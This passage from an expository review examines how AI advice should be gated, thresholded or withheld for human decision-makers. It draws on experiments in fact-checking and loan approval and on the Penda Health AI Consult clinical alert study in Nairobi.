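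This pattern resembles alert fatigue more than the cry-wolf effect, because the advice was never wrong. It also fits Steyvers and Mayer's assumption that unnecessary advice makes people less attentive. But the advice may still have looked wrong to some experts, because those who had already picked a good option would see the AI recommend a different one and couldn't learn that both were good. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between how often the AI disagreed with experts and how often they later accepted its advice, but they studied so few experts that they could have missed a moderate link.

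Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the benefit to the lower mental burden of evaluating advice. But in their statistical model, reduced burden accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point difference in experts' acceptance. Participants also reported their burden after finishing the decisions, so those who had accepted more advice may have remembered the task as easier. Experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations did not rise measurably, which is evidence against the idea that they valued the advice more because it was scarce.

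Higher acceptance has to make up for the advice that people never see. Suppose an AI withheld a quarter of its advice at random, as in this experiment, and acceptance stayed at the rates in the table. Experts would accept advice in about 40 of every 100 decisions, compared with 38 if the AI always advised. Everyone else would accept it in 51 instead of 73. Random withholding would therefore benefit experts very little and leave everyone else much worse off. A system that withheld only redundant advice would lose less, but it would have to identify which advice was redundant.

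As predicted, limiting the volume of advice did not by itself improve accuracy for most participants. Experts may be an exception, since an exploratory analysis found that withholding advice had a more favorable effect on their final answers than on other participants'. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so it is unclear whether any benefit to experts would last for months or whether the other participants would get used to sometimes receiving no advice.

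### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy was nearly the reverse of a gate. The AI decided the cases it was confident about without a person, and people saw its predictions only for the uncertain cases.

The study compared participants' accuracy with the AI's at each level of the AI's confidence. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web for evidence. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, following it would be right half the time. Participants who saw that figure were right 62% of the time, so their own judgement improved on the AI's. When the AI gave a statement an 81% chance of being true, following it would be right 81% of the time, but participants who saw that figure were right only about 78% of the time because they sometimes wrongly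 overruled the AI.

People who saw the AI's prediction made more accurate decisions than the AI alone when it put the chance that the statement was true between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, the AI alone was more accurate. In effect, the AI should decide alone once it is about 67% to 69% sure of its answer. A developer of gated advice might instead start showing people its predictions at that level of confidence.

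People did worse than the AI on confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Statements that participants called definitely false were true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. If so, making the AI more credible would help little, which weakens one of the main arguments for a high cutoff. Professionals may differ, because the radiologists mentioned earlier gave the AI too little weight but showed no sign of overconfidence.

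The accuracies given earlier for this experiment were estimates from its first stage. The researchers then tested five policies on new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | The AI's prediction | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | Only the average for the uncertain cases | 74.7% |
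| People decide every case | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| People decide every case | The AI's exact prediction | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | Only the share of all statements that are true | 68.9% |

Accuracy was 73.3% when the AI decided every case alone. People therefore raised accuracy when they handled only the uncertain cases and lowered it when they had the final say on every case.

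The test confirmed that hiding the AI's predictions on uncertain cases does almost no harm when the AI decides the other cases. Hiding them also reduced the time participants spent per statement from an average of 20 seconds to 16, counting automated statements as zero. Part of this reduction came from automating slightly more cases. When people decided every case, they averaged about 45 seconds, even with the AI's exact prediction shown.

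The three-level display comes closest to gated advice with a clear label for uncertainty. It showed people a probability of 24% for likely false statements, 57% for uncertain ones and 81% for likely true ones. People did as well with it as with exact probabilities, and much better than without any AI prediction. This fits the prediction that a graded display can work well, but gives no reason to prefer exact probabilities over a few levels. It also suggests that withholding advice does little harm if people understand why none is shown.

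The simplest cutoff rule would have withheld many of the uncertain predictions, but participants were no less accurate when they saw these predictions. They seem to have given them little weight, which people can do when the display shows how unsure the AI is.

Withholding AI advice may work better in other tasks. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which better AI information reduced people's effort by nearly 40%, enough that they performed better with a less precise AI. In the fact-checking experiment, people put in only about 10% less effort when they saw the AI's predictions. Effort may fall further in a job where people review similar cases all day and have little reason to check the AI.

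Agarwal and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o, also estimated the results with a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. If people responded to its predictions as they had to GPT-4o's, accuracy would fall to 83.0% with people making every decision and rise to 86.7% under the best mix of human and AI decisions. In that mix, people would decide about 14% of the statements, compared with 45% for GPT-4o. These projections are based on how people behaved in 2024, and people might overrule a more capable AI less often.

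The best policy cannot be used where the law or an employer requires a person to make the final decision. It is also best only if both kinds of error are treated as equally harmful. A hospital that considers a missed diagnosis far worse than an unnecessary test would need different ranges.

### A yes-or-no signal for loan decisions

Lenders often keep a person in charge of large loans, partly because of legal liability. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested whether these decisions improve when people see less detail from the AI. They asked 149 US loan specialists, with an average of 12 years in the field, to approve applicants who would repay on time and reject the rest. The applications came from real borrowers, so the researchers knew who had repaid.

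Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions. In one, they had no AI. In another, they saw the AI's score from 0 to 100 for the estimated probability of repayment. In the other three, they saw only whether that score was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70.

Dreyfuss and Hoong calculated the threshold of 50. They show that, under certain conditions, the best threshold for dividing the scores is close to the point at which someone with only the AI's score would change their decision. The specialists earned the same bonus for a correct approval as for a correct rejection, so that point was a 50% chance of repayment. The alarm rule gives the same threshold when both kinds of error do equal harm.

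Removing information can improve a specialist's decisions. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a score of 55, but the specialist dislikes something in the application. A specialist who sees the 55 may reject the applicant. One who sees only that the score is above 50 is more likely to approve, because the score might be 90. The AI had access to everything in the application, so approval was the better choice on average. Hiding the exact score can also do harm, because a specialist who would have approved a score of 90 may reject the same applicant after seeing only "above 50". An experiment is needed to find out which effect is larger.

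| What specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Exact score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

The signal at 50 was better than the exact score by four percentage points, or about three after adjusting for which applications each specialist saw. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with that signal. The signals at 30 and 70 were no better than having no AI. A developer who picked a threshold by intuition could therefore lose the whole benefit. Many specialists said they would set the threshold above 50.

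This result is evidence against the prediction that a graded display works better than a single division. The fact-checking experiment, where three levels did as well as exact probabilities, falls between the two. One likely reason for the difference is that the fact-checkers could find evidence the AI lacked, and an exact probability helped them weigh it. The loan specialists had nothing to add to the AI's score. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, so most of their departures from its advice were mistakes, and a display that reduced those departures was bound to help. Pushing people towards the AI's answer could do harm if they have useful information of their own.

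The loan experiment also did not test whether to withhold advice, since the yes-or-no signal appeared for every application. Scores of 51 and 99 produced the same message, whereas a gate would have hidden the first and shown the second.

The two research teams disagree about whether thresholds should vary between people. Dreyfuss and Hoong predicted a further gain of 2.5 percentage points if each specialist had a personal threshold based on past decisions, which would have given about 45% of them a threshold other than 50. Agarwal and colleagues found that tailoring their policies to different kinds of participant would hardly improve accuracy. Neither team tested personal thresholds on new decisions, but the contrast between experts and others in the finance experiment suggests that people differ enough to make such a test worthwhile.

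### Setting alert levels at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a one-year internship. In 2025 it gave half of these officers AI Consult, a program that reviews the electronic record during a visit and comments on possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the program used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

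An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's reviewers rated 85 of 100 sampled responses as 4 or 5 on a five-point scale for quality, and found none harmful. However, clinicians used the program in only about 60% of visits, and often did not act on its advice even when it was correct.

The new version ran in the background. Whenever a clinician finished a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the program assigned it one of three colours:

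- Green meant no concerns, and the clinician saw only a tick.
- Yellow meant moderate concerns. A bell appeared, and the clinician could choose whether to read the comment.
- Red meant a safety-critical problem. The comment appeared in a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

AI Consult thus gates its advice with two cutoffs, one for offering a comment and one for interrupting. Penda set these cutoffs by writing instructions for the language model, with definitions and examples of red, yellow and green responses for each part of the visit. The instructions classed missing vital signs as red, for example, because a clinician needs them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. The German mammography software instead compared a numerical score with a threshold.

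The first settings produced too many red alerts. The model flagged real gaps in patients' medical histories, but clinicians could not have filled them without drastically changing how they worked. Korom and colleagues report that the excess was obvious immediately in live testing, and that too many alerts may lead clinicians to ignore them. Penda made the instructions more lenient and stopped the model from recommending tests that the clinics did not have. These changes support the prediction that developers must reset a cutoff at each site, because the same comments might have been reasonable in a hospital with more staff and equipment.

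A software fault added to the problem. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert while writing the next part of the record, this triggered a review of the unfinished part, which often produced another red alert, and so on. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this, because the alerts came at the wrong time.

The green tick was also a late addition. Before Penda added it, clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case a warning was still coming. The tick marked silence explicitly, a problem COMPOSER's designers had left open for cases their sepsis model could not classify. This is further evidence that people try to interpret silence and that a developer can influence how they interpret it.

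### Unresolved warnings and clinical errors

The study randomly assigned clinicians within each of 15 clinics to work with or without the program. The analysis covered 20,589 visits handled by clinicians with the program and 18,990 by those without it. The program also reviewed the second group's records but did not show those clinicians its comments, so the researchers could count the warnings they would have seen.

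Penda tracked the share of visits in which the last review of any section was still red. At first this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the warnings resolved hardly more problems than those who did not. Penda's own reviewers judged most of the red alerts to be good. Some clinicians received them too late because the program slowed as more people used it. Others completed the record after the patient had left to collect medicines.

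Penda made the program faster, adjusted its instructions again and began to coach clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how to use the alerts, and each clinician received their own figure for unresolved warnings and a comparison with other clinicians. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20% among clinicians with the program and stayed at 40% among those without it.

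Results varied widely between clinicians. The tenth with the best records cut the share of visits they left in red from about 20% to almost none. Those with the worst records slipped back towards the end of the study, which Korom and colleagues interpret as a sign that they had stopped engaging with the program.

Some clinicians seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the first review of any section was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the program, but stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. A successful AI adviser may therefore need to give fewer warnings over time. A developer who saw only the fall in warnings could mistake it for a loss of sensitivity.

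Independent physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which clinicians had used the program. In the main study period, which followed the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That works out to diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits instead of 35%, and treatment errors in about 49% instead of 57%. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant.

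The improvement over time suggests that the response to alerts mattered as much as their content, as it seemed to with sepsis alerts. But Penda changed the program's speed, instructions and coaching at about the same time, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

The physicians' ratings also provide a check on the colours. The table shows the share of visits with an error for each colour of the program's last review, with both groups of clinicians combined.

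| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Errors were most common after red, less common after yellow and least common after green, except for tests, where the colour did not predict errors. More than half of the treatment plans left in yellow contained an error, but clinicians could ignore the yellow bell. A third of those left in green also contained one, so a clinician who took the green tick as proof of a sound plan would often have been wrong. These figures are for the colours that remained after clinicians had a chance to respond, and the alerts' precision may have differed when they first appeared.

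The ratings were imprecise. Two physicians who reviewed the same record agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. They also judged only the written record, so an alert that prompted a clinician to write down a question already asked would reduce the errors they found without changing the patient's care. This could account for some of the 32% fall in errors in medical histories, the largest of the four reductions.

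The Penda study compared filtered advice with no advice. No group of clinicians saw every comment as a pop-up, so the benefit may have come from the advice itself, with the filter mainly keeping clinicians willing to use it. The effect on patients is also uncertain. In telephone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the program said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients did not respond to the calls.
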